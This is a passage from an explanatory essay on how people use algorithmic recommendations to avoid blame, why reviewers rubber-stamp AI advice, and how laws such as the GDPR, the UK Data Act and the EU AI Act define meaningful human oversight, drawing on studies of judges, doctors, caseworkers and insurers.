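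In their second study, Köbis and colleagues also let participants choose whether to delegate, and predicted that more would do so when the instructions could be vague. About half delegated, whichever method of instruction was available. When people wrote instructions in their own words for the die game, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. In the tax game, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%, a small but reliable difference. Afterwards, 74% of the participants in both games said they would rather do such a task themselves next time.

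None of those participants faced punishment, so the experiments can test only whether people were protecting their consciences. Tontrup and Sprigman tested that motive more directly in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT make the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% used ChatGPT, even though it made the experiment take much longer and they had no practical reason to use it.

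Participants who used ChatGPT gave away significantly less. Generous types were more likely to use it than selfish ones, which is consistent with people who find selfishness uncomfortable having more use for an excuse. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it. But participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their giving. People who had already decided to keep more may have convinced themselves that the AI was responsible. ChatGPT also did little more than deliver the result, which makes it closer to a spokesperson than to a deputy.

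A machine seems a poor choice for escaping other people's blame. Steffel's participants looked for a delegate with status and official responsibility, and an algorithm has neither. Leib and colleagues cite research by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms. Career and legal risks may still give people reasons to follow a machine's recommendation, but these experiments did not include such risks.

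### Between a die and a deputy

In Zurich, a die protected the dictator much less than a human delegate did. A machine is like a die in that it can't lose money or feel ashamed, but it seems to many people to make choices, as a human delegate does. Kirchkamp and Strobel mention interviews from 1995 in which 83% of computer science students credited a computer with some aspect of agency, such as making decisions, and 21% held it morally responsible for wrongdoing. Leib's judges gave an AI adviser nearly as much of the responsibility as a human one.

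Feier's algorithm was much like a die, with no name or voice and a failure rate that everyone could see on a chart. Going by the Zurich results, it should have protected delegators less than a person did, but it protected them at least as well. A human delegate may protect people mainly by giving others someone else to punish. Nobody could punish the delegate in Feier's experiment, which would explain why a person had no advantage over the machine.

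Bartling and Fischbacher's measure assigns more responsibility to delegators when their delegates comply more reliably, as machines often do. Suppose a delegate would report the die rolls honestly unless asked to do otherwise. Asking a person for maximum cheating raises the chance of it from zero to 42%, and that person's agreement raises it to 100%, so the delegator bears 42% of the responsibility. Asking GPT-4 raises the chance to 93%, so the delegator bears 93%, or all of it if a machine, like a die, can't be responsible for anything.

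Observers may blame people who delegate to a machine less than the measure implies. Punishers in Coffman's study were somewhat lenient even when the go-between was powerless, and a machine that follows instructions is much like that go-between.

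## How a recommendation protects the person who follows it

A recommendation protects the manager who has to approve the algorithm's plan if people blame her less for a mistake she made by following it than for one she made by overriding it. She could sign a bad plan, or she could reject a good one and close the wrong clinic on her own judgment. Patients lose out either way, but they may blame her less if she signed, because she can say that the hospital's own software picked the clinic. If she overrode it, she has to explain why she thought she knew better.

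### How sure she must be before she overrides

Suppose that one of the two clinics is the right one to close, that the manager cares only about blame, and that nobody blames her if she gets it right. Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *F* be the blame she expects for following a wrong recommendation, and *O* the blame she expects for overriding a right one. If she approves the plan, her expected blame is *pF*. If she overrides it, her expected blame is (1 − *p*)*O*. Overriding is better for her only if *pF* is larger than (1 − *p*)*O*, which rearranges to:

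*p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*)

If people would blame her equally for following a wrong plan and for rejecting a right one, the threshold is 50%, so she rejects any plan she thinks is more likely wrong than right. This is also best for the patients if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

If they would blame her three times as much for a wrong override, the threshold rises to 75%. Suppose she thinks the plan is 70% likely to be wrong. Counting *F* as one unit of blame, she expects 0.7 units if she signs and 0.9 (30% of 3) if she refuses, so she signs a plan she believes is probably a mistake. People also approve bad plans because they are busy or not paying attention, but this manager has read and understood the plan.

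The bias can also favor rejecting the recommendation. Patients who distrust software might blame her three times as much for signing a bad plan as for rejecting a good one. She would then reject any plan that she thought had more than a 25% chance of being wrong, including one that was 70% likely to be right.

The same calculation explains why she might not check the plan. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is wrong, and she could pay for an independent review that flags 80% of wrong plans and 20% of right ones. If the review flagged her plan, the probability that it was wrong would rise to about 63%. If she would be blamed equally for either mistake, she would override a flagged plan, and the review would cut her chance of a wrong decision from 30% to 20%. But if a wrong override brings three times the blame, 63% is still below her threshold, so she would sign whatever the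 result. She therefore skips the review, which would cost money without changing her decision. It might also hurt her, because after a failure her critics could point to a warning she had ignored.

Few managers care only about blame. A manager who also cares about the patients would have a threshold between 50% and the figure that is best for her.

### What the fear of overriding costs

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess (2022) model how the fear of wrongly going against a recommendation affects the quality of decisions. A person chooses between a safe action and a risky one after an algorithm has recommended one of them. She might be a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial (safe) or release him (risky). She has information the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court, while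 the algorithm uses patterns from many past cases. The judge and the algorithm's designer want the same thing, except that the judge suffers an extra loss if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

If a wrong release and a wrong jailing are equally bad for a judge, she releases a defendant when the probability of trouble is 50% or less. If the algorithm has recommended jail and a wrong release would now be three times as bad for her as a wrong jailing, she releases him only when the probability is 25% or less. She has to be at least 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong, as the manager did.

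A judge who fears overriding a recommendation makes less use of what she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess give an example with two random numbers between 0 and 1. The risky action goes badly if the numbers add up to 1 or more. The person sees one number, and the algorithm sees the other and recommends the safe action if it is above one half. The table shows how often she would choose wrongly, calculated from their formulas on the assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that she is equally afraid of overriding either recommendation.

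| How the person decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Without a recommendation | 25% |
| With a recommendation, and no extra cost for a wrong override | 12.5% |
| With a recommendation, when a wrong override costs three times as much | About 16% |
| Always follows the recommendation | 25% |

A moderate fear of overriding the algorithm removes about a quarter of its benefit, and an extreme fear removes all of it. In this example, the person and the algorithm are equally well informed. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when the person knows much more, a recommendation she is afraid to override can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation.

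The designer could let the algorithm answer "don't know" in borderline cases, or withhold its risk score there. The person deciding would then use her own judgment, and nobody could blame her for going against a recommendation. The designer could also make the algorithm less likely to recommend whichever action people are most afraid to reject. These changes assume that the designer knows how strong the fear is, and that observers don't read a withheld score as a warning.

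Reluctance to override a recommendation could come from anticipated regret as easily as from fear of other people's blame. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same formulas from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A person who compares her result with what she would have got by following the recommendation will regret a failed override even if nobody else hears of it.

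### Bail judges in Kentucky

It is hard to tell whether people follow a recommendation because it protects them or because they learn something from it. The economist Alex Albright had an unusual chance to separate the two reasons in her study of 131,000 bail decisions by Kentucky judges.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, who sets bail within minutes. The judge can require money for release or grant what *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calls lenient bail, which requires none. Before June 2011, officers scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly of their criminal history, and could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. That month, a new state law recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. The law didn't change the scoring, and a judge could override the recommendation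 by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Before a law recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, judges granted it in 31% of those cases. Afterwards, the rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, for which there was no recommendation. The judges already had the risk levels, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if it only informed them. The increase is consistent with the recommendation making mistakes less damaging to them.

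Part of that rise might still come from new information. The law also made officers discuss the risk level with the judge, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, she compared cases just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. She estimates that the recommendation alone raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30% to 40% over the 16% rate in cases just above the line. She also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

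This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence that avoiding blame is the reason. The state legislature wrote the recommendation, so judges may have taken it as what the state wanted and followed it out of duty. Albright's evidence about blame consists of anecdotes. Judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment.

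Elections provide a better test of the blame motive, because they change how closely the public watches a judge but not the information the algorithm uses. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Some of these judges may have become tougher on defendants who looked dangerous, whatever the algorithm recommended, but either way they seem to have been protecting themselves more than the public.

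In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation protected judges only up to a point. Even after the law, they required money bail in more than half of the cases where the recommendation was not to. This is partly because people can see a judge's mistake when someone he releases is arrested again, but not when he jails a harmless person, who never gets the chance to show that he would have behaved. Judges therefore get almost no blame for wrongly overriding a lenient recommendation, and a cautious judge has little reason to follow one even if doing so has become safer.

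A more pessimistic 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society reports that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Both findings could be right, because Albright measured the terms of bail rather than the number of people in jail, and some defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway.

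It is also unclear whether more overriding would improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. McLaughlin and Spiess's warning about wasted knowledge matters less if the judges' private information mostly misleads them. A judge who follows a good algorithm out of fear may make better decisions than one who overrides it.

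### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following an AI's unusual advice, because courts favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this concern on American adults, as potential jurors. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a lower rating means a higher risk of liability.

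In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans, German adults and German physicians. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than the public's.

The last column of the table shows how sure a doctor who cared only about avoiding blame would have to be that the AI was wrong before rejecting its advice. It comes from applying the override threshold to these ratings, with the distance between a rating and 7 as the amount of blame. The conversion is rough, since the scale measures reasonableness and wasn't designed for this arithmetic.

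| Who judged | Dose the AI recommended | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 3.87 | 72% |
| US adults, 2020 | Unusual | 5.09 | 4.55 | 56% |
| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 4.74 | 59% |
| US adults, 2023 | Unusual | 5.16 | 5.03 | 52% |
| German adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.24 | 4.73 | 56% |
| German adults, 2023 | Unusual | 4.80 | 4.94 | 48% |
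| German physicians, 2023–24 | Standard | 6.03 | 5.31 | 64% |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | Unusual | 6.07 | 5.79 | 57% |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

Every group was hardest on the doctor who rejected standard advice, which is unsurprising because he gave the patient five times the normal dose against the advice of a computer that turned out to be right. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the later study found no reliable difference in how any group judged doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it. Falling back on standard care did not make doctors safer, as the legal scholars had expected it would, but following the AI did not help them much either.

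Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose was rated 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 3.87. Agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points in both cases, nearly twice as much as giving the standard dose did (0.68).

Among the Americans in 2023, agreeing with the AI made a difference of only 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the protection was about a third as large as in the earlier study. The later study worded the question differently, and people may have changed their minds about medical AI since the first one. It is hard to know which figure is closer to what a jury would do. Jurors would also hear rival experts argue about whether the doctor should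 have followed the AI's advice.

*How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023) suggests that few doctors use computer aids for diagnosis partly because they also worry about their patients' opinion of them. In the study, 730 British adults imagined an appointment at which such an aid recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. Both before and after learning how serious the illness was, participants were more satisfied with the doctor, and more likely to recommend him, when he followed the aid's advice. But the aid always recommended the test, so they may have liked the doctor for being thorough rather than for following the aid. Patients might respond less well to an aid that advised against a test they wanted.

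### Protection or exposure

Jurors may prefer a doctor who followed the AI to one who rejected it for two reasons. Compared with having no AI, following its advice could reduce a doctor's blame, or rejecting it could increase his blame. In both cases, he would need a stronger reason to override the AI, but he would welcome having it only in the first. Tobia and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations because every doctor in their study had AI advice.

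In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, a team led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University gave 1,334 American adults the story of a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions there was no AI, in some the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in others the AI had found it. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein concluded that missing something the AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by the radiology software company AZmed, reports that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality.

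According to the notes to an episode of the medical podcast Code & Cure, which describe the same experiment, the radiologist gained little protection when the software had also missed the abnormality. AI therefore seems mostly to add blame for radiologists who disagree with it. In the experiment on selfish advice, by contrast, people who had followed an adviser's recommendation lost about a fifth less than people with no adviser. The difference may arise because a radiologist's job is to find what others overlook, so pointing out that the software also missed the bleed is a weak excuse, while someone who takes selfish advice can at least claim that the adviser influenced him.

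*If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that when jurors were told the AI's error rates, they judged radiologists who had disagreed with it less severely. This makes sense because if most of the software's alarms are false, a careful radiologist will dismiss most of them and occasionally dismiss a true one. A juror who knows only about the true alarm will find the mistake much harder to forgive.

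Doctors expect blame both for wrongly overriding an AI and for wrongly following one. In the interviews reported in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about the legal risk of acting against an AI's recommendation. But one psychiatrist said that if a colleague simply trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault". If doctors expect equal blame for the two mistakes, the threshold stays at 50%, however much they fear being sued. Fear of blame makes them more likely to follow the machine only if they expect more blame for wrongly overriding it (*O*) than for wrongly following it (*F*).

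### A check that other people can see

The manager skipped the independent review because it could not change her decision. She might still order it if other people would then blame her less.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment by researchers from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall on how radiologists work with AI. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a hypothetical malpractice case in which the radiologist read the patient's scan either once or twice, reaching the same wrong conclusion either way. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care if he read it once, compared with 53% if he read it twice.

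Jurors may be right to treat a second reading as a sign of care, and a hospital that requires one gives its radiologists a reason to examine the scan before they agree with the software. But jurors see only that the second reading took place, so a radiologist who cared only about avoiding blame would read the scan twice, however carelessly, and then agree with the software regardless of what the scan showed.

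## When approval becomes a rubber stamp

Approval is a rubber stamp when the person signing approves bad proposals as often as good ones. A radiologist who would agree with the software whatever the scan showed hasn't made a decision, no matter how long he looked at the scan or how hard he tried.

You can't tell from a manager's approval rate whether she is really deciding, because the rate doesn't include which recommendations she rejected. Critics and employers often argue about it anyway. If she signs 97% of an algorithm's recommendations, critics say she can't really be deciding, and her employer replies that she must be, because she rejected 30 last year.

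Suppose the hospital's algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations a year about beds, shifts and equipment, and 50 of them are bad. Two managers each review all 1,000 and reject 30. One rejects only bad recommendations, so she catches 30 of the 50, or 60%. The other rejects 30 at random, so he can expect to catch about 3% of the bad ones, or one or two a year.

| | Manager who rejects only bad ones | Manager who rejects at random |
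|---|---|---|
| All recommendations approved | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |
| Good recommendations approved | 950 of 950 (100%) | about 921 of 950 (97%) |
| Bad recommendations approved | 20 of 50 (40%) | about 49 of 50 (97%) |

The difference between the last two rows is 60 percentage points for her and zero for him. He wouldn't improve by rejecting more. If he rejected half of the recommendations at random, he would reject half of the bad ones and half of the good ones, and his approval would still carry no information about which were good.

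This test requires knowing which recommendations were bad. Waiting for failures reveals only some of them, because a bad plan can turn out well by luck and nobody learns how a rejected plan would have turned out. The hospital could instead plant bad recommendations among the real ones and count how many each manager rejects. Twenty planted recommendations would be enough to tell these two managers apart. The one who rejects at random would reject three or more of them only about one time in fifty, while the other would almost always reject at least three.

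### Planting wrong recommendations

Researchers have run similar tests on caseworkers and doctors. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 Los Angeles nonprofit caseworkers who help people apply for benefits such as food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%.

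The best comparison comes from the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. On these questions, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without a suggestion, 72.9% with a correct one, and 18.5% with a wrong one. On the four easy questions in this set, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, so it misled many people who would have answered correctly on their own.

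The caseworkers may have accepted the chatbot's wrong suggestions as often as its correct ones. They accepted 73% of the correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, 81.5% of their answers were wrong too, although some of them may have picked a different wrong answer. How often caseworkers agreed with the chatbot did not depend reliably on its quality, and their opinion of its accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Some caseworkers were more inclined to agree than others.

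Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time still got nearly a quarter of the questions wrong, mostly because they rejected good advice. Like the manager who rejects at random, they turned down plenty of suggestions without picking out the bad ones.

The chatbot still helped on average, raising scores from 49% to 70%. Blindly approving a good adviser's answers can therefore produce better results than working alone, but the benefit comes entirely from the adviser, and the approval does not protect against the adviser's mistakes.

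Doctors' experience can affect how easily a wrong AI estimate misleads them. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk that was either sound or deliberately wrong. When a patient had cancer and the AI suggested otherwise, residents in their first three years of training recommended the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the AI was right. Residents in their fourth and fifth years hardly changed their decisions.

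Experience protected people less in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Who decided | Compared with | Right in the comparison | Right after wrong advice |
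|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits caseworkers (Gosciak and colleagues) | No advice | 38% | 18.5% |
| Radiology residents, years 1–3 (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Correct advice | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Radiology residents, years 4–5 (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Correct advice | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |

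The last column roughly shows how often people caught the wrong advice, though it doesn't count those who rejected it and then made their own mistake. The senior residents probably did so well partly because the errors were large, with the wrong risk estimates 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sound ones, and partly because they read tidy written findings instead of interpreting images. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only ten people.

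Teaching doctors about AI does not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished, but half of the doctors were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

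A warning about the particular recommendation seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT. Half of the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so a wrong recommendation might still be rated green if all the models made the same mistake.

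Most of these experiments included far more bad advice than the hospital manager would see. The advice was wrong in half of the cases in the residents' study and in half of those given to the misled doctors in Pakistan. If only 50 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, she will probably trust the algorithm more than the participants did and catch a smaller share of its mistakes. But she can phone the clinic or ask a colleague, which they couldn't do.

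### Why people approve bad proposals

Approval can become a rubber stamp for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know enough to spot a mistake will still miss it when given more time, and training won't help if the reviewer has four hundred files to sign by Friday.

The junior residents probably lacked knowledge. But knowledgeable people can also check the wrong thing, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. For each of 16 questions, 46 dermatology doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. The AI made enough errors that the researchers didn't need to plant any. Overall, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

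In 48 cases, the doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these (65%), so they did not simply rubber-stamp the AI's answers. But this depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported the AI. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source did, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

They were therefore checking whether the sources supported the answer, which is easier than checking whether the answer is right. This shortcut is sensible because the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors reviewing a question saw support for its answer, and 66% of the time when they didn't. It fails when the AI cites something plausible for a wrong answer. The sample is small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they had already started to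 believe the AI.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help. An approver might verify a plan if that takes five minutes, but sign it unchecked if verifying it would take a week.

Time pressure is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in Hindi's article *Green* (2025), says that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who judged tissue samples with AI help gave up a correct judgment after wrong advice about equally often with and without time pressure. They did so in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. That total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so the 7% can't be compared with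 the figures in the table. When the experts did give in, time pressure made their estimates worse. Caseworkers with a chatbot also spent about as long on each question as those without one, 37 seconds against 38, and still missed its errors.

A reviewer's attention can fail even when she has enough time. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper on supervising software agents, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe how a supervisor's attention drifts and oddities come to seem normal. The experiments provide little evidence about this. The caseworkers agreed with the chatbot about as often at the end of the 45 questions as at the beginning, but one sitting is very different from a year in the job. The hospital could test for the problem by planting errors in a manager's first month and again in her twelfth.

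A reviewer may also have nothing to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten videos. In each video, the drone got into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The remaining actions included the right one in every video except the last, where every action led to a crash so that all participants had a failure to judge.

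People with one available action decided faster and more accurately than the others, as expected, because the AI had already found the answer. They also felt less responsible for the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ reliably in responsibility, accuracy or speed, so having even one alternative was apparently enough to make people feel that the decision was theirs. People with one action did not hold the drone's developer more responsible in turn, so some of the responsibility they gave up seems to have disappeared.

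Participants could always refuse every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and refusing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and worry that designers will offer such choices to keep overseers formally involved. More troubling, the two-action result suggests that a designer might make an overseer feel responsible by adding one useless option, without giving her more control. The experiment didn't test that, because its AI never paired a good action with a deliberately useless one. The hospital manager faces a similar choice if the algorithm's plan reaches her on the day the money runs out and she has no other plan to sign.

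Reviewers who expect more blame for a wrong override than for a wrong approval may approve a proposal even after finding the mistake in it. Participants in these experiments did not have to face real patients afterwards, so the results don't show how common this is. Organizations could find out by asking approvers for an anonymous opinion of each proposal before they sign. If approvers flag bad plans privately and then approve them, they need protection from blame more than training.

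### Insurers' doctors and case managers

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly approved claim denials with almost no review. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the ProPublica reporters Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described a system that flagged claims where the diagnosis didn't match the tests or treatments that Cigna would cover for it. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the system sped up payments and that patients had already had their treatment when the reviews took place.

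The reporting doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. If the software matched diagnoses and treatments perfectly, most may have followed Cigna's policy. But doctors who signed denials without opening the files could not have caught the software's mistakes.

NaviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need to stay in rehabilitation. Ross and Herman reported for the health news site STAT that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that employees who missed it risked discipline or dismissal (*UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, 2023). UnitedHealth said that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. If the reporting is right, a case manager who knew that a patient wasn't ready to go home would still have had a strong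 personal reason to agree with the prediction, and more time with each file would not have removed it.

### What the law counts as a human decision

Governments relied on human approval before they had much evidence that it worked. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that people were unable to do the checking the policies expected of them, and that the policies made faulty algorithms seem legitimate. Twenty of the policies restricted only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency might avoid the restriction by adding a human signature. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

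Some later evidence is more encouraging about people's abilities. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, that let American child-protection workers use an algorithm when deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The workers did not follow the algorithm mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

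That is a serious counterexample to the claim that people can't work well with algorithms. It is weaker evidence about sign-off, because these workers used the algorithm as one input to their own decision rather than approving a finished one. Gosciak's caseworkers, who came closer to approving finished decisions, did about as badly as Green would have predicted.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has the same loophole as Green's 20 policies. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision with serious effects that rests "solely" on automated processing. European regulators tried to close the loophole in guidance adopted in 2018, which said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

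The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case drivers brought against Uber. The company had deactivated their accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that this review was little more than "a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber hadn't explained what qualified the employees to judge. The court considered whether the reviewers could have made a real decision, and didn't need to know how often they had overruled the software.

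In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a bank loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not have calculated the score.

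The ruling makes it harder to hide behind a human signature, but a lender can rely heavily on a score without its staff being rubber stamps. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. A loan officer might agree with nearly every score because she never looks, or because the scores are nearly always right and she catches the exceptions. The two managers with the same 97% approval rate differ in this way.

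In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the test into statute. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate someone. The act also relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions, so an organization can often make them without meaningful human involvement, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

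A statement that a person has the final say is poor evidence that any of these tests would be met. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers, whose entry in a public algorithm register states that a caseworker makes the final decision. The paper examines possible failures and reports no actual ones. It suggests that caseworkers may trust Avola because it appears simply to apply the law, and so may see no reason to question its recommendations.

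Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

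On paper, Article 14 addresses most of the causes of rubber-stamping. It deals less with the blame an overseer might face for stopping the system, and an overseer who meets all its conditions could still miss most errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. To meet their standard, the hospital would have to find out how many bad plans its managers reject, which none of these legal tests directly requires.

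## When the person who signed takes the blame

Suppose the hospital manager signs the algorithm's plan, the north clinic closes, and a patient dies on the long drive south. People will say it was her decision, because she signed it. Whether she deserves the blame depends on two conditions that philosophers have discussed since Aristotle. She must have had some control over the outcome, and she must have known what she was doing or been at fault for not knowing. Aristotle excused people who acted under force or in ignorance, but not a drunk man who didn't know what he was doing, because he could have stayed sober.

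Both conditions are matters of degree. A manager who had a week, a staff of analysts and a workable alternative had more control than one who got the plan an hour before the money ran out. A manager also has less excuse for missing a mistake on the first page of the plan than for missing one buried in the algorithm's code.

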